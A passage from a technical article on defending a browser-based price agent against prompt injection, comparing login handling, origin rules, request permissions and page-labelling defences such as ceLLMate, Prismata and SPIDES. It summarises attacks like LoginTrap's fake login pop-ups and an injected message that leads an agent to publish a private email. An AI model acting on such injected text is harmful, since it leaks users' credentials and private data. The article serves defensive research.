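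If a site doesn't offer restricted accounts, the operator can open an ordinary account with no saved card, no order history and an email address used for nothing else. That account may not show the negotiated prices, though, and the site may forbid second accounts. The operator also needs a separate account for each retailer, which adds passwords to manage and logins to renew.

A narrow account still exposes whatever the job needs to read, in this case the retailer's negotiated prices, which a rival would like to have. The account also lets the wholesaler recognise the agent, so the wholesaler could show it false prices every night.

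### Keeping the password out of the context window

In Playwright's example of a saved login, the commands type the email address and password into the form. If a model writes those commands, the password is in its context window, and the harness may resend it to the model at every later step. A hostile page can then capture the password if its text gets the model to type it again.

The LoginTrap attack by Guo and colleagues, published in August 2026, shows how easily this can happen. To lure the agent from a copied page to a fake login page, the attacker has a language model write a pop-up message that suits the page. The attacker tries the message on two other models and has it rewritten if they don't choose the login button. The attacker doesn't know the user's task or which agent will visit.

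Guo and colleagues tested four models on 80 copied pages and 1,175 ordinary tasks: GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. On average, the agent entered the fake login path in 93% of attempts and gave up private information in 86%. In a further test with nine attempts per page, every page succeeded at least once against every model. With GPT-4o in three different agent programs, the pages' success rate ranged from 68% to 89%.

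Every attempt began in a fresh Chrome instance, but this offered no protection because the private information (invented for the test) was in the background notes the agent received with its task. The 86% figure is probably too high for a current agent on a legitimate site, since the tested models are older than today's most injection-resistant ones and the attacker controlled the whole page. But an agent can't reveal a password it was never given, whichever model it uses.

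The harness can therefore log in before the model starts. A short fixed program opens the wholesaler's login page, checks the origin, enters the password and hands the browser to the agent. If the login expires during the run, the agent stops and the program logs in again. The developer has to repair this program whenever the login page changes, which is the kind of work scraping agents were meant to spare developers.

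Some harnesses instead give the model a placeholder and insert the password when the model fills in the form. The earlier attack on Browser Use showed that an attacker can try to have the placeholder entered on another site, so the harness should insert the password only on the wholesaler's origin. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that Google Password Manager can sign Chrome's agent in after the user confirms, without giving the model direct access to stored passwords. The need for confirmation makes this unsuitable for an unattended run.

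### Limiting which sites the agent can contact

Once the agent has logged in, it can read private data without knowing any password. The operator then needs a way to stop it from sending that data elsewhere or misusing the account.

Under the origin rule that Trail of Bits proposes, an agent can contact any site until it has read something. After reading from one origin, it can contact only that origin, and after reading from several, it can't send any requests. Each attached file counts as a separate origin. A web search counts as several because its results come from many sites, so the agent can search only before it has read anything else.

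In the wholesaler session, the rule would prevent the agent from sending negotiated prices to a shop, but not from posting them as a public question on the wholesaler's own site. The rule could also block some logins, because many sites have their login page on a different host, and therefore a different origin, from their catalogue. This problem mostly goes away if the harness logs in before the conversation begins. Trail of Bits says the rule needs more research and reports no test of it.

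Chrome's design lets an agent work across several sites. Parker describes two sets of origins for each task, one that the agent may only read and one where it may also click and type. A gating function decides which origins are relevant to the task without seeing web content, so a hostile page can't influence it directly. If an advertisement's frame comes from an origin outside both sets, the model doesn't receive it. Chrome also requires any address the model writes itself to be a known public one, since an invented address could contain private data.

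For the price agent, a manufacturer's product pages could be in the first set and the wholesaler's site in the second. Text from the manufacturer might still mislead the agent about the wholesaler's prices, but the agent couldn't type those prices into a form on the manufacturer's site. If the task needs two sites in the second set, private data can move from one to the other. The first version of Chrome's system, in December 2025, tracked only the second set. Parker gives no success rates.

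### Limiting what the agent can do on a site

A rule about origins can't distinguish viewing a price from ordering the product, because both happen on the same site. A rule about clicks has trouble too, since the same kind of click can do either. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) instead checks the requests that the browser sends to the server. The browser has to send a request to the address that handles orders, however the agent reaches the order button.

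The site supplies an "agent sitemap", which lists what each important request does, such as "view cart" or "place order". A model reads the user's task, but no web pages, and selects the permissions that the task needs. The user confirms them once at the start, and a browser extension then blocks every request they don't cover. The wholesaler's agent would have permission only to view products.

Meng and colleagues tested the enforcement with 12 scripts that attacked GitLab, a site for software projects, as if an attacker already had full control of the agent. The attacks included deleting projects and adding an attacker's login key. The extension blocked all 12 when the permissions were set to reading and commenting on issues. It increased page load times by between 7.25% and 15%, depending on the length of the sitemap.

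Each of these attacks needed an action that the permissions excluded. ceLLMate can't stop an attacker from misusing a permitted action, and it doesn't track whether hostile text influenced a request. For example, an agent with permission to comment can put a secret in a comment. Similarly, an agent limited to orders under $50 can place two $49 orders unless the policy also counts orders.

The sitemap also takes work. The researchers wrote theirs by hand for 51 GitLab functions, and somebody has to update a sitemap when the site changes. If the wholesaler doesn't publish one, the operator could write a short one for the few requests the price agent needs, which is reasonable for one wholesaler but not for 40 shops.

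Prismata, by Villa, Tan and colleagues, works without help from the site. For each button or link, a model decides whether the task requires it. The model's input contains only the task, that element and the elements that enclose it, so a hostile review elsewhere on the page can't affect the decision. A second procedure works inwards from the outermost element and looks for signs such as a "Reviews" heading, so it can mark the reviews as untrusted before a model reads them. Ordinary code then removes what the task doesn't need and disables forbidden buttons.

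Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7% in tests with three kinds of hostile pop-up on simulated websites. It also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed without an attack from 29.9% to 26.6%, a loss of about one success in nine. For a set of 20 tasks, it raised the cost of the models from $1.11 to $1.62, even with stored labels reused wherever possible.

A model still assigns the labels, and it can make mistakes. In some places, neither procedure can keep the attacker's text away from that model, because the text encloses a button and no heading comes before it. Villa and colleagues found this in about 0.1% of more than 90,000 cases of untrusted text on real pages.

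### Labels from the site's operator

Zverev and colleagues argue that only a site's operator reliably knows who wrote each part of a page and who may see it. In SPIDES, the operator records this in the page's HTML with two labels. The integrity label shows whether the operator vouches for an element, and the reader label lists who may receive its content. A wholesaler could mark its menus as trusted and its suppliers' descriptions as untrusted, and let only the customer and the wholesaler's own site receive the negotiated prices.

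The harness replaces untrusted and private text with variables before the main model sees the page. The model can pass a variable to a second model that has no tools, as in the dual-model pattern, or reveal the text in its own context. After it reveals a supplier's description, SPIDES treats the whole context as untrusted. After it reveals a negotiated price, anything the context has influenced may go only to readers permitted to see that price, unless an exception applies.

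SPIDES checks each action against two conditions. The first holds if neither the context nor the action's input contains untrusted text. The second holds if the receiving origin o satisfies

o ∈ R_arg ∩ R_ctx,

where R_arg is the set of permitted readers for the variables in the action's input and R_ctx the set for the context. A click, page load or form submission on a trusted site may use the customer's account, so it must meet the first condition. The same actions on an untrusted site need to meet only one of the two, as does filling in a form anywhere without submitting it. If an action fails, the harness asks the user.

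This would also protect a password from an attack like LoginTrap. The operator supplies the password as a variable that only the wholesaler's site may receive. If hostile text leads the agent to enter it elsewhere, the context is already untrusted and the receiving site isn't a permitted reader, so both conditions fail. But while the context is trusted, the agent may send private data to any site, even one that isn't a permitted reader. Because of this exception, SPIDES can miss the model's own mistakes, as it is built to stop attackers.

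The researchers built 28 linked websites with 470 pages, including a shop, a social network and a search engine. They wrote 56 benign tasks, 22 of which required the agent to move data between origins, and 56 attacks, half aimed at stealing private data and half at making the agent do something unauthorised. They ran everything five times with each of five models. None of the attacks succeeded against SPIDES, and the agent completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the benign tasks, depending on the model. The table gives rounded averages calculated from the results for different types of task.

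| Model | Benign tasks completed without a defence | With SPIDES |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% |

Opus 5.5 did better with SPIDES partly because SPIDES hid login details and phishing messages from the main model. The provider's safety filters sometimes blocked tasks that showed the model such text. The average cost per task roughly doubled, from $0.17–$0.66 to $0.37–$1.42.

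In 50 of the 56 attacks, the researchers assumed a worst-case attacker who dictates the main model's actions, so the result doesn't depend on how well a model resists injection. In the other six, which used false data, the models gave their own replies.

The result depends on several assumptions about the sites, the browser and the user. Site operators have to label their pages correctly and keep the labels up to date. The user has to list the sites whose operators they trust, and may have accounts only on those sites. The browser and the websites must have no conventional security flaws. The user also has to recognise which requests for approval are safe. In the benign tests, the researchers approved every request, so the completion rates don't apply to an agent that runs with nobody there to approve requests.

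Zverev and colleagues labelled their own test sites, so their result of zero shows that the rules cover these attacks when the labels are right, but not how often a real wholesaler would mislabel its pages. Missing labels are a particular danger because SPIDES treats an unlabelled element on a trusted site as trusted and public. If the wholesaler forgot to label its suppliers' descriptions, the agent would read them as if the wholesaler had written them.

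### Whether to separate origins when there are no accounts

Zverev and colleagues argue that separating origins is neither sufficient nor necessary for security. They support each claim with a case from their tests, in which they compared SPIDES with Wang and colleagues' policy, which requires approval for transfers between origins.

In the first case, a direct message on a social network told the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. Both are on the same origin, so the transfer policy didn't ask for approval, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. SPIDES let the agent type the address into the profile but blocked the click that would have published it. (It assumes that sites don't act on text before someone submits it, which isn't true of every site.)

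In the second case, the agent had to take a product name from a site with special offers and look up the regular price on a search engine. This is harmless, but the transfer policy required approval in all 25 runs, while SPIDES required none in 21 of them.

The first case matters much less for the original price agent, which has no accounts and therefore no recovery email address to steal or profile to publish it in. SPIDES would also have little to protect, because it treats everything on an untrusted site as public and treats actions there only as ways to send data out. The researchers labelled the user's instruction as public too, so a hostile shop could still obtain a list of rival shops from it. The operator would have to supply the list as a private document to protect it.

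Separating origins is not enough for this agent, because a reviewer can post a false price on the same origin as the real one. SPIDES can keep the false price from triggering a purchase, but the agent can still report that price to the user.

Separation isn't strictly necessary either, since some transfers are harmless here too. But it barely restricts the price agent, which never has to carry text from one shop to another. An agent that must find products on one site and look them up on another wouldn't have this advantage, because it needs the kind of transfer in the second case.
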